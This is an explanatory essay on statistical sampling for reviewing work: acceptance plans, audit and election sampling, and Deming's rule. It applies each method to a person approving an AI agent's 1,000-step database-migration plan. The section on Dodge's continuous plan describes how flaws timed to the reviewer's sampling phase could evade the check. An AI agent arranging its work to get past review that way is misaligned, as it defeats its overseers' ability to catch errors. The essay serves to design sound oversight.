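A plan with very few flaws, or very many, usually shows it early. *Double sampling* takes advantage of this by drawing a small first sample and a second one only if the result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 with c = 3 against this double plan, for a batch of 1,000:

- Check 88 items. Accept the batch if one or none is defective, and reject it if four or more are.
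- If two or three are defective, check another 88. Accept if the total is four or fewer.

The two plans have almost the same operating characteristic curve. Both accept about 8% of batches that are 5% defective, and the double plan accepts slightly more of those that are 1% defective (98% against 97%). On average, the double plan needs 106 checks when 1% of the items are defective and 113 when 5% are. The average peaks at about 131 when the rate is near 3%, where the decision is hardest.

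The approver can do 88 checks in a working day. With a plan at 1%, she would need a second day about one time in five. NIST points out that the drawback of these savings is not knowing how much inspection each day will require. The chapter also describes staged sampling as impractical when each result takes days to arrive.

In *sequential sampling* she decides after every step whether to accept, reject or go on. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the usual rule during the 1940s. It compares how probable the results so far would be at the two flaw rates, and stops when one probability is enough times larger than the other. With rates of 1% and 5% and risks of 5% and 10%, she accepts the plan if the first 55 steps are clean. Each flaw postpones acceptance by 40 steps, to step 95 after one flaw and step 135 after two. She rejects if she finds two flaws in the first nine steps, three in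 the first 49 or four in the first 90.

By Wald's approximations, this takes about 81 checks on average for a plan at 1% and 58 for one at 5%, compared with 128 for the single sample. The average peaks at about 98 for plans in between, though any one plan can take far more. The approver has to draw steps in random order from the whole plan and keep to the stopping rule. Stopping whenever the count looks good leaves the risks of a wrong decision unknown.

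### Full review of rejected plans

Sampling only sorts plans into accepted and rejected, so someone must still deal with the rejected ones. If the agent corrects only the flaws found in the sample and resubmits the plan, the next sample may miss the flaws that remain. A 1,000-step plan with 50 flaws has an 11% chance of passing each time, and if it comes back five times almost unchanged, it has more than a 40% chance of passing at least once. ISO's 1999 edition forbids this and requires the supplier to re-examine every item and correct or replace the bad ones before offering the lot again.

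Dodge and Romig's scheme also required a full review of every rejected lot. The *average outgoing quality* is the share of defective items that remains, averaged over accepted and rejected lots. If Pa is the probability of acceptance and p the incoming flaw rate, NIST gives it as

Pa × p × (N − n) / N

The factor (N − n)/N appears because the inspector also corrects whatever turns up in the sample. The average number of items inspected per lot is n + (1 − Pa)(N − n). For 1,000-step plans, with n = 100 and c = 2:

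| Incoming flaw rate | Average steps reviewed per plan | Flaws remaining on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 171 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 391 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 894 | 0.5% |

When 5% of incoming steps are flawed, fewer flaws remain after review than when 2% are, because nearly all of the work gets a full review. The remaining rate peaks at about 1.2%, when roughly 2.2% of incoming steps are flawed. This peak is the *average outgoing quality limit*. The long-run average cannot be worse than this, however bad the incoming plans are, provided that the full reviews catch every flaw. Worse plans do take longer to review, and 894 checks take about 75 hours.

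The limit applies to the long-run average, not to any particular plan. When incoming plans are 5% flawed, each outgoing plan either has been fully reviewed and has no flaws, or was accepted without full review and still has about 5%, so none has 0.5%. Dodge and Romig published one set of tables that limits the risk of accepting any single bad lot, and another that limits the long-run average. Someone approving a single database migration needs the first kind. A company that runs hundreds of small plans a month, and can tolerate a bad one, may prefer the second, which usually takes fewer checks.

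### Plans that keep coming

A reviewer who sees the same agent's work every week can use earlier results to decide how strict to be now. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the simplest such scheme, Romboski's from 1969. The reviewer checks 20 steps of each plan and accepts the plan if she finds at most one flaw. After a rejection she allows no flaws until a plan passes, then allows one again.

Always allowing one flaw would accept 94% of plans at a 2% flaw rate, but also 52% at 8%. Never allowing any would cut these to 67% and 19%. Switching between the two rules accepts 92% at 2% and 28% at 8%, with the same 20 checks. Only agents whose flaw rate stays high are penalized, because their repeated poor plans keep the reviewer on the stricter rule.

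MIL-STD-105 was built around rules like these. The standard went through several revisions, including version D in 1963 and version E in 1989. Under version E, inspectors start on *normal* inspection and change as follows:

- They move to *tightened* inspection, usually with a lower acceptance number, when they reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row.
- They return to normal after accepting five lots in a row.
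- They may move to *reduced* inspection, with smaller samples, after accepting ten lots in a row with few defects in total, if production is steady.
- They stop sampling altogether once they have rejected five lots under tightened inspection, until the supplier corrects the cause.

The switching rules provide much of the protection. Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme*, calculated what share of lots version D would accept over a long run. For one set of plans with an AQL of 0.4%, it would accept 99.8% of lots with a defect rate one-fifth of the AQL, 86% at the AQL and 23% at three times the AQL. A buyer who used the tables but ignored the switching rules would stay on normal inspection, with 125 checks and one defect allowed, and would accept about 56% of lots at three times the AQL.

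Brown and Rutemiller also report that critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, thought the rules were too harsh on good suppliers. Version D stopped sampling after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection. The Japanese standards body preferred to stop only after five rejections on tightened inspection, and the 1989 version has the same rule.

The current international successor is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), whose third edition replaced the 1999 one in January 2026. The new edition keeps the switching rules and adds *skip-lot* inspection, in which a supplier with a good enough record has only some of its lots inspected, chosen at random. It no longer prints the operating characteristic curve for each plan but explains how to calculate one. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026), a member of an American standards committee,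 says that ISO's editors introduced several errors into the final draft. His column, which appeared in April, says the corrections are still to be made before publication, but ISO lists the standard as already published. A reviewer who relies on the new tables should therefore check for corrections. Vandenbemden also says that a revision of the American version, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, is planned.

ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users to apply it separately to each process. For an AI agent, a new model or substantially rewritten instructions are best treated as a new process. The approver should then return to normal inspection, no matter how good the old record was.

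### Dodge's continuous plan

Some work arrives as a continuous stream rather than in batches. For example, an agent may handle customer records all day, and waiting for 1,000 steps to accumulate would delay inspection. Harold Dodge published a method for such streams in 1943, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarises. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good. He then checks only a fraction, chosen at random, until he finds a defective unit and returns to checking every one.

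Suppose the reviewer requires 100 clean steps in a row and then checks one in ten, and that 1% of the steps are flawed. The chance that 100 steps are all clean is 37%, so she often has to restart her count, and she reviews 173 steps on average to get a clean run. In the sampling phase, she finds a flaw about once in every 100 steps she reviews, so sampling lasts 1,000 steps on average before she returns to full review. A whole cycle therefore averages about 1,173 steps, of which she reviews 173 + 100 = 273, or 23%. The 900 steps she doesn't review contain nine flaws on average, so the flaws she misses make up 0.77% of all steps.

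So she reviews about 23% of the steps and removes about 23% of the flaws, which is no better at this flaw rate than reviewing the same share at random. The plan helps when the flaw rate changes. If the rate falls to 0.1%, she reviews only 11% of the steps. If it rises to 5%, she reviews 95% of them and only 0.25% remain flawed. The highest average flaw rate after review is about 1.1%, which occurs when roughly 2% of the steps are flawed to begin with.

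That limit depends on a steady flaw rate. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) worked out limits for plans like Dodge's without this assumption. In a simple worst case, a producer's steps are all perfect during full review and all flawed during sampling. In each cycle, the reviewer passes 100 clean steps, then samples for ten steps on average before catching a flawed one, by which time nine flawed steps have gone through. Nine flawed steps in every 110 is 8.2%, more than seven times the limit. An agent that isn't hostile might still come close to this if it does easy, repetitive work during full review and reaches the hard part of the job just as the reviewer switches to sampling.

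Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) describes sampling plans that avoid the assumption, based on work by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz. The US Census Bureau was using one of them to control errors in coding and punching cards, clerical work much like an agent's. In the simplest version, the reviewer divides a 1,000-step plan into 100 groups of ten and checks one random step from each group, in order. If she finds a second flaw, she stops sampling and reviews every step in the remaining groups.

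Each step in a group of ten has a one in ten chance of being checked, so for every flaw the reviewer finds by this random sampling, she misses nine on average. She never finds more than two flaws by sampling, so on average she misses no more than 18, or 1.8% of the plan. This limit holds however the flaws are arranged, as long as nobody can predict which steps she will check. Girshick repeats Wald and Wolfowitz's point that even someone deliberately trying to push the average above the limit could not do it.

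But the demon could still choose where the flaws went, and Girshick points out that this could make the outgoing quality so uneven that the long-run guarantee would lose much of its value. In the database plan, all 18 flaws might fall in the steps that copy customers' payment details.

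## Audit sampling by money and by votes

The sampling plans above count every flaw equally, so a wrong date format weighs as much as a lost payment record. An auditor can't ignore the size of errors this way. A company with 400 errors of $2 each has nearly accurate accounts, but a company whose only error is a $40 million sale that never took place does not. So the auditor checks whether the errors could add up to enough to change what a reader concludes from the accounts. Election auditors similarly check whether the count could contain enough mistakes to have changed who won.

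### What the auditor has to rule out

Until about 1900, many audits covered every transaction. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, the rapid growth of companies ended this practice, but for decades auditors had no agreed way to decide how much to check. In 1955 the institute published the sample sizes that several accountants thought necessary for the same case and found "no clear-cut pattern".

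The AICPA points out that accounts differ from most things people sample. The total has already been calculated, so the auditor tests that figure rather than estimating an unknown one. Accounts also tend to contain a few very large amounts and many small ones. In one AICPA example, a company buys $2 million of equipment and buildings in a year. Five purchases make up $1.6 million of this, and 400 smaller ones make up the rest. The auditor covers 80% of the money by reading the documents for those five purchases.

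The current rules for auditing American listed companies are in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees those companies' auditors.) They use these terms:

- *Tolerable misstatement* is the most error, in money, that an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong once errors in other accounts are added.
- *Expected misstatement* is the error the auditor thinks the account contains before he tests it. The more he expects, the larger the sample he needs.
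- The *risk of incorrect acceptance* is the risk that the sample supports the recorded figure when the figure is materially wrong. It corresponds to the consumer's risk in a factory.
- *Sampling risk* is the possibility that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion from the one he would reach by testing everything in the same way.
- *Non-sampling risk* covers the other ways he can go wrong, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise an error in a document he has read.

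Auditors also face a risk of incorrect rejection, but the PCAOB treats it mainly as a matter of efficiency, because further work would normally show that the account was right.

A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not non-sampling risk. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts on a company's books. However many letters he sends, he won't learn about debts the company never recorded. The paragraph that defines non-sampling risk is the only one in AS 2315 due to change on 15 December 2026, so the rules on designing and evaluating samples stay the same. The change is part of a package, which the PCAOB had postponed, built around a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work.

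### Tests of controls and discovery sampling

An auditor often tests a company's *controls* before testing the amounts. Controls are the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. The auditor counts payments rather than dollars in this test, because the rule should apply to small payments as much as large ones.

In the PCAOB's example, the auditor can accept a control that fails up to 5% of the time. If he finds no failures in 60 items, he may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If he finds two or more, he may conclude that it is too high. The PCAOB leaves the case of one failure to his judgment. The reason is that, by the binomial formula, a control that fails exactly 5% of the time would produce no failures in 60 items 4.6% of the time, at most one 19% of the time, and at most two 42% of the time.

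A failed control doesn't always mean a wrong amount, since a payment without an approval may still be genuine. The approver of the 1,000-step plan can use the same kind of test. Suppose the agent's instructions require it to count the rows after every copying step. If she checks 59 copying steps and all of them include the count, she can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the plan's copying steps lack it. The test measures only how often the count is included, so the copies could still be wrong.

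Auditors use *discovery sampling* to mean taking a sample large enough that it will very probably include at least one example of something, such as a forged signature, if it is more common than a chosen rate. The sample size comes from the formula for the detection probability. One example is enough to end the test and start an investigation, and the PCAOB tells auditors that an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader reassessment than an error does. The name is misleading, though, because a sample that would very probably expose a forger behind 1% of the payments would usually miss a single forged payment.

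### How sure audit firms want to be

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports the sampling rules described by the national offices of six firms, including the four largest. For tests of controls, most firms wanted 90% or 95% confidence, though one went as low as 60%. The firms nearly always planned for no failures and tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10%. At 90% or 95% confidence, those inputs give samples of 22 to 59 items.

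For tests of amounts, every firm's range reached about 95% confidence, but the lower ends ran from 63% down to 30%. The firm that went down to 30% did so when it judged an account to be low-risk and other tests had already given good evidence about it. Auditors can reason this way because they rarely rely on a single test. The appendix to AS 2315 sets out the reasoning as a formula:

acceptable risk for the sample = overall audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error)

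An auditor might put an account's inherent risk at 100%, the chance that its controls miss a serious error at 50%, and the chance that other tests miss it at 30%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor can accept a 33% risk of incorrect acceptance from the sample, because 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. The PCAOB says this is a planning aid and not a complete mathematical formula. The calculation treats the risks as independent, and the auditor has to judge the inputs.

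The approver should therefore be careful about copying an auditor's sample size. If she checks 25 steps because auditors often check that many, finds no flaws, and has no other evidence about the plan, it could still contain up to about 110 flawed steps at 95% confidence.

Five of the six firms let staff choose items for control tests haphazardly, meaning with neither a random method nor a deliberate pattern. Only one of the five said it required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues mention evidence that auditors struggle to pick unbiased samples this way, and note that a spreadsheet can draw a random one. Their survey covers the firms' written policies in the mid-2010s, so it doesn't show how closely staff followed them.

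### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

For tests of amounts, the dominant method at these firms was *monetary unit sampling*, which the AICPA calls probability-proportional-to-size sampling. Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $10 million on 5,000 invoices. The auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $500,000, expects none and wants 95% confidence. He treats each of the ten million dollars as a separate item and samples from those. If at least $500,000 is misstated, at least 5% of the dollars are misstated, so the rule of three gives a sample of 3 / 0.05, or 60 dollars.

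He can't check a dollar by itself, so each dollar he draws brings in the whole invoice it belongs to. The usual way to draw them is at regular intervals:

1. He divides the tolerable misstatement by 3 to get a *sampling interval* of about $167,000 ($166,667).
2. He picks a random starting point within the first interval, say the 40,000th dollar.
3. He goes down the list of invoices keeping a running total, and selects the invoice that contains the 40,000th dollar, then the one that contains the 206,667th, and so on every $166,667 to the end.

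This gives 60 selections. An invoice for $166,667 or more is too big to fall between two selected dollars, so he is certain to pick it. An invoice half that size has a 50% chance of selection, and a $1,000 invoice has a 0.6% chance.

The method works however the false $500,000 is divided up. If the company invented some of the invoices, and they lie in random order on the list, the chances are:

| How the false $500,000 is divided | Chance of picking each false invoice | Chance of picking at least one |
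|---|---|---|
| 1 invoice of $500,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 invoices of $125,000 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 50 invoices of $10,000 | 6% | 95.5% |
| 500 invoices of $1,000 | 0.6% | 95.1% |

If he had instead drawn 60 of the 5,000 invoices with equal chances, he would have had only a 1.2% chance of picking the single false invoice for $500,000.

The method assumes that an invoice can't be wrong by more than its recorded amount, which holds for overstatements. But if a clerk enters a $100,000 invoice as $100, the auditor has a 0.06% chance of picking it, and no chance if the clerk leaves it out. The PCAOB tells auditors to look for omissions by sampling from a source that includes the missing items. For example, an auditor can pick shipping documents and check that the company billed each shipment.

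The same goes for a step that the agent forgot to put in its plan. Neither a sample nor a full review of the 1,000 steps can include it. The approver could instead pick tables from the old database at random and look in the plan for the step that copies each one.

### Projecting an error to the whole

An auditor projects the errors he finds in a sample onto the items he didn't check. In the PCAOB's example, he checks 50 of 1,000 items, or one in 20, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and projects $60,000 for all 1,000.

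In monetary unit sampling, auditors project each error separately. Suppose one of the 60 selected invoices is recorded at $2,000 but should be $1,500. The error is 25% of the recorded amount, a percentage called the *tainting*. The invoice represents one interval of $166,667, so the projected error is 25% of that, or $41,667.

The true total could be higher than the projection, so he also needs an upper limit. With no errors, the limit at 95% confidence is three intervals, or $500,000. One completely false invoice would raise the multiplier from 3 to 4.75. He applies this increase of 1.75 only to the tainted part of the interval, $41,667, which gives an upper limit of $500,000 + 1.75 × $41,667, or about $573,000. This exceeds the tolerable misstatement, so he can't accept the $10 million balance because of the $500 mistake.

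The sample failed because he had planned it for no errors. If he had expected $100,000 of misstatement, he would have subtracted 1.6 times that from the tolerable amount under the AICPA's method, leaving $340,000. The interval would have fallen to $113,333 and the sample risen to about 88. The same $500 error would then have given an upper limit of about $390,000, and he could have accepted the balance. Likewise, an approver who expects an occasional flaw and would still approve the plan needs the larger sample from the start.

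One expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes don't project a sample error to the full population because the error looks small. In the AICPA's worked example, which uses a $5,000 sampling interval, six errors totaling $1,426 project to $13,000, with an upper limit of $35,253. The largest, a $1,000 error on a $10,000 invoice, adds only $1,000 to the projection because the auditor checked every invoice of that size, so it doesn't represent any unchecked ones.

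An auditor who samples groups at different rates projects the errors in each group separately and adds the results. Suppose someone approving a plan checks 40 of its 800 copying steps and 60 of its 200 steps that set access permissions, and finds one flaw in each group. The best estimate is 20 flaws among the copying steps and about three among the permission steps, or about 23 in the whole plan.

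### Testing every item by software

Since companies keep most of their records electronically, auditors can sometimes test every item, which removes sampling risk. For example, software can compare the quantity on each invoice with the quantity shipped and flag any that disagree. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) set rules for such analysis, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who investigate flagged items have to determine whether they reflect errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls. If they test only specific items they have chosen, they have to consider whether the rest could reasonably contain a material misstatement.

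Some firms asked whether testing every item and finding no exceptions is enough evidence by itself. The PCAOB declined to say, because circumstances vary. It suggested that after matching invoices to shipments, the auditor might still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. The invoices and the shipping records both come from the company's own systems, so they can match even when both are wrong.

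The approver could run a similar check on her plan. A short program can confirm in seconds that each of the 800 copying steps names a table that exists in both databases. It can't check whether the agent chose the right table, so she still needs the sample to find that and other kinds of flaw.

The amendments don't cover artificial intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of comment letters this spring urged the regulator to put AI and private equity's growing role in accounting firms at the top of its agenda.

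### Auditing an election

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand and keep going until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. Under the definition in Stark (2023), the audit will not change a correct outcome, and if the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct it is at most the *risk limit*, which the officials choose in advance. Like the 95% confidence level, the risk limit describes the procedure, so a limit of 10% doesn't mean that the announced winner has a 10% chance of having lost.

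The most efficient version is the *ballot-level comparison audit*. As IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) describes it, people read a random sample of ballots and compare each reading with the machine's record of the same ballot. (IFES is the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which advises countries on running elections.)

Suppose the machines report 52,500 votes for Alice and 47,500 for Bob, a margin of five points. If Bob really tied or won, the machines overstated Alice's lead by at least 5,000 votes. A machine can add at most two votes to her lead by misreading one ballot, when it counts a vote for Bob as one for Alice. So the machines must have misread at least 2,500 ballots, or 2.5%. The chance that a random sample of n ballots misses all of them is at most 0.975^n, which falls below 10% at 91 ballots.

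A sample planned that tightly has no way to recover from an error. The comparison method that Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark explained to general readers in 2012 therefore adds a safety margin, typically 3.9%. The course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive a more general form of it. If the sample shows no discrepancies, the number of ballots needed is

n = 2 × 1.039 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin

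For a 10% risk limit and a margin of 0.05, this gives 95.7, so officials have to check 96 ballots. If the machine counted one of the sampled ballots for Alice but the paper is blank, the required sample rises to 123. If the paper shows a vote for Bob, it rises to 233.

The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so 96 ballots are enough in a city or a large state, but only if the paper is trustworthy. If someone has removed or replaced ballots, checking the machines against the remaining paper won't reveal it, just as confirming recorded debts won't reveal unrecorded ones.

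Many places can't match each ballot to a machine record. They have only totals for each precinct or batch, and checking a total means counting every ballot in the batch by hand. Georgia's 2022 batch audit handled more than 231,000 ballot cards, compared with an expected 103,000 or so. Stark's newer method, ONEAudit, treats each ballot in a group as if it had the group's average vote, so officials can sample single ballots even when they have only group totals. Stark estimates that it would have needed about 1,300 cards in Georgia. For a presidential election in California with a 5% risk limit, it would need about 70 ballots if the reported results were accurate, while a batch audit would need about 26,700.

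Officials can also save work by recording which contests appear on which cards. *More Style, Less Work* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2021) gives the example of a countywide contest that appears on one card of a four-card ballot. If officials draw from all the cards, three out of four are irrelevant, so drawing only from the cards that carry the contest cuts the expected number of draws by 75%. Likewise, an approver worried only about access permissions should draw from just the 200 steps that set them.

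### When a sample can support the whole conclusion

Checking 60 invoices can support a $10 million balance, and checking 96 ballots can support an election result, because each item can add only a limited amount of error. An invoice can overstate the balance by no more than its recorded amount, and a ballot can change a margin by at most two votes. A wrong conclusion therefore requires either many errors, which a sample is likely to include some of, or an error in a large item, which the auditor can identify beforehand and be certain to check.

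A single formula covers both cases. Give each item a ceiling, the most harm it could do, and let U be the sum of the ceilings. Let T be the smallest total harm that would change the conclusion. The auditor draws items at random, with chances proportional to their ceilings. If the actual harm is at least T, the flawed items must have ceilings that add up to at least T, so each draw has at least a T/U chance of hitting one. The chance that n draws all miss is at most (1 − T/U)^n, and to bring it down to a risk r he needs about

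n = ln(1/r) × U/T

For the invoices, U/T is $10 million / $500,000, or 20, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so n is 60. For the ballots, U/T is 200,000 votes / 5,000 votes, or 40, and ln(1/0.1) is about 2.3, so n is 92, one more than the exact calculation gives because the formula is an approximation.

The formula works well for flaws scattered through a plan. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps would take at most ten minutes to repair, and the approver would reject a plan that needed more than 500 minutes of repairs. U is 10,000 minutes and U/T is 20, so she needs 60 checks, the same number as the auditor of the invoices.

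Step 612, the premature deletion, breaks the condition because its ceiling is far above 500 minutes. It is equivalent to an invoice larger than the whole tolerable misstatement, which an auditor would always check. If the approver can list 30 steps whose failure would be that serious, she can check all 30 and then about 59 of the remaining 970, and these 89 checks fit into her day. Making the list is difficult because steps, unlike invoices, don't come with a stated ceiling.

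She might try to get a ceiling from the plan by counting the records each step changes. Suppose the company has a million customer records, and the plan copies each one and then deletes the original, which makes two million changes. If she can tolerate 40,000 wrong changes, she needs 150 selections, one for every 13,333 changes. The deletion in step 612 accounts for a million changes, so it takes up 75 of the selections and she is certain to check it. The other 75 fall on copying steps, so she has at most 76 different steps to read.

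But counting records gives the wrong ceiling for some steps. A step that switches off the nightly backup changes no customer records, so she would never select it. A step that gives an outside contractor access to everything might change only one. As with the $100,000 invoice entered as $100, the number she uses to set the chance of selection has little to do with the harm.

The formula also assumes that the total harm is no more than the sum of the separate ceilings. This holds for dollars in an account, but often not for steps in a plan that depend on each other. Suppose step 200 saves the backup in a folder for temporary files, and step 590 empties that folder. Either flaw would be minor alone, but together they destroy the backup.

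The approver can make the condition hold more closely. A ballot has limited influence because election rules allow each voter one vote in a contest, and she can impose similar rules on the plan. For example, the database can refuse any step that changes more than 5,000 records, and refuse all deletions and access changes unless a named person unlocks them. The system then sets the ceilings on ordinary steps, so they don't depend on her guess or the agent's description. She has to read in full only the steps that need unlocking.

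## Whether the unchecked steps resemble the checked ones

The approver's bound on the flaw rate holds as long as she draws the steps at random, wherever the flaws are and whoever wrote the plan. But in many cases she has seen the agent's earlier work and may know roughly how often it makes mistakes. Depending on what she knows, a day of sampling can give her a lot of information or none about the steps she didn't read.

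### Mood's theorem

The statistician Alexander Mood showed in 1943 that if every item in a batch has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others, then the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the remainder. W. Edwards Deming used this result to argue against sampling inspection in a 1950 book, according to *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors.

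Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of getting each step wrong, regardless of what happened in the other steps. The steps are then like separate tosses of a weighted coin, so if the approver reads 100 of 1,000 steps, she should expect 36 flaws among the other 900 whether she found none in her sample or ten.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 100 clean checks let her say with 95% confidence that the plan has at most 28 flaws. Her procedure still rarely leads to a false claim, because with this agent she would get a clean sample only 1.7% of the time. When she did, the claim would be false about nine times in ten. If she knows that the rate is a steady 4%, she should ignore the bound and expect 36 flaws.

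The theorem explains why the textbook inspector who sampled five items from each lot of 50 gained so little by rejecting 18.5% of the lots. The 45 items he didn't inspect contained 1.8 defective ones on average, in accepted and rejected lots alike. *Acceptance Sampling*, the chapter that gives the example, notes that the rejected lots were hardly worse than the accepted ones once he had removed the defective items he found. The rejected lots were then about 3.7% defective and the accepted ones 3.6%, so he had no good reason to send the rejected lots back.

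Case and Keats compared the sample with the rest of the lot under five assumptions about how the number of defective items varies between lots. They found that the assumption in Mood's theorem, a binomial distribution, makes sampling "useless and inappropriate". How far a real case departs from it depends on how much the plans vary. If V is the variance of the number of flaws from plan to plan, and p is the average flaw rate, the covariance between flaws in the sample and flaws in the rest is

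n(N − n) / (N(N − 1)) × [V − Np(1 − p)]

If an agent makes mistakes independently at a constant rate p, the number of mistakes in a plan of N steps has variance Np(1 − p). If the number varies more than that from plan to plan, finding a mistake in the sample raises the number to expect in the unchecked steps, and if it varies less, finding one lowers it. For example, if an agent always makes exactly ten mistakes per plan, each one the reviewer finds leaves one fewer in the unchecked steps.

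The approver can estimate V if somebody has reviewed a few earlier plans in full. If 1,000-step plans average ten flaws each, a steady agent's plans would usually have between four and 16. Counts of 0, 1, 0, 48 and 1 also average ten, but in that case a sample would quickly show her whether she had one of the good plans.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

When the sample carries no information about the rest, checking a step helps only with that step. Suppose a check costs k1 and a flaw that escapes costs k2. Reviewing n of the N steps then costs, on average,

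n × k1 + (N − n) × p × k2

Checking a step costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average, where p is the fraction of steps that are wrong and k2 is the cost of letting a wrong step through. The net saving is the same for every step, so the cheapest choice is always to check nothing or to check everything. Deming's rule is to check nothing if p is below k1/k2 and everything if it is above.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality engineers, repeats two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a finished set cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective, and only 15 in 100,000 were. The company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost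 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking would save money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes, and 0.1% did, so the store should have checked every transaction.

A check takes the approver five minutes, so her break-even rates are:

| Extra time lost if a flaw escapes | Flaw rate above which she should check every step |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1% |
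| 500 hours | 0.017%, or one in 6,000 |

If 0.5% of the agent's steps are flawed, the reviewer should skip checking the date formats and read every step that could destroy the customer records. The rule is most useful when she applies it separately to each kind of step, because the harm from a missed flaw varies far more than the effort of checking.

The rule rests on four assumptions, as SPC for Excel lists them:

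- The buyer is considering only one kind of part.
- The buyer tests the finished product before it leaves.
- The product fails that test if the part is defective, and passes if the part is good.
- Replacement parts are available.

The company moving its database may have no such final test. If a step copies the wrong column, nobody may notice until a customer complains, so k2 has to cover the damage as well as the repair. Discussing product testing in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) writes that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the resulting lost business. That makes his own k2 hard to estimate.

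Puntel considers the rule unworkable for most incoming goods. The cost figures come from several departments, and including slightly different items can reverse the decision. Analysts who are unsure tend to overstate k2, so full inspection becomes the habit. The rule also needs an accurate value of p, which only inspection can provide, and p may change.

In 1985 Papadakis examined several factory cases and found that practice agreed with the rule, and that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that firms would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases this didn't happen over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Papadakis also notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot results over time with limits that signal when a process has changed, and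 that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector.

Even a buyer who accepts batches without routine inspection must keep sampling a little, because, as SPC for Excel warns, the buyer needs to know that the supplier's process is still steady. Puntel objects that control charts use samples too, so Mood's theorem counts against them as much as against acceptance sampling. This objection is only half right. The theorem applies while the flaw rate stays fixed, and control charts are meant to detect whether it has changed. But acceptance sampling can also catch a change if it makes a batch much worse than usual. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that the classical sampling plans include limits on risk to protect against such outliers.

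An approver should therefore ask whether she has grounds to call her agent steady. Deming wrote that a manufacturing process reaches statistical control only after workers remove unusual causes of variation one at a time. According to Michel Baudin's blog, manufacturers who have given up acceptance sampling usually accept goods from trusted suppliers without inspection, and inspect everything from new or doubtful ones until quality improves. Baudin adds that in high-technology industries a product is usually obsolete by the time its process is mature. An agent that gets a new model every few months similarly has little time to become steady.

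If the agent is steady, correcting the flaws a reviewer finds won't improve its next plan. Deming attributed about 85% of quality problems to the system and 15% to particular workers or machines, and thought it pointless to show a worker in a steady process his defective items. For an agent, changing the system means rewriting its instructions, giving it better tools or replacing the model.

### When plans differ in quality

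Sampling is informative when some plans are much worse than others. The 1961 University of Copenhagen report *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* uses a simple model of this, in which each batch has one of two flaw rates.

Suppose half of all plans are good, with 0.1% of their steps flawed, and half are bad, with 5% flawed, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions at the start. The approver checks 50 steps and finds no flaws. The probability of that result is 0.999^50, or 95.1%, for a good plan and 0.95^50, or 7.7%, for a bad one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that she has a good plan rises from 50% to 95.1 / (95.1 + 7.7), or 92.5%.

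| Result of 50 checks | Chance that the plan is a good one | Flaws expected in the other 950 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 50% | 24 |
| No flaws | 92.5% | 4 |
| One flaw | 19% | 39 |

Deming's rule no longer minimizes her average time. Suppose each missed flaw takes up 200 minutes of her time, so the break-even flaw rate is 2.5%. The average rate over both kinds of plan is 2.55%, so under the rule she checks everything, which takes 83 hours. Checking nothing takes 85 hours on average because of the missed flaws. If she checks 50 steps, accepts the plan if they are clean and otherwise reads the whole plan, she spends about 50 hours on average. The 50 checks take about four hours, and from them she can usually tell which of Deming's two choices suits the plan.

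If she spends her whole day checking and finds no flaws in 100 steps, the chance that the plan is good rises to 99.3%. But each step of a good plan still has a 0.1% chance of a flaw, so there is a 59% chance of at least one flaw in the 900 steps she hasn't read. The checks are strong evidence that the plan is good, but they don't help her tell whether a particular unread step, such as step 612, is one of its rare mistakes.

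### How AI agents' mistakes are distributed

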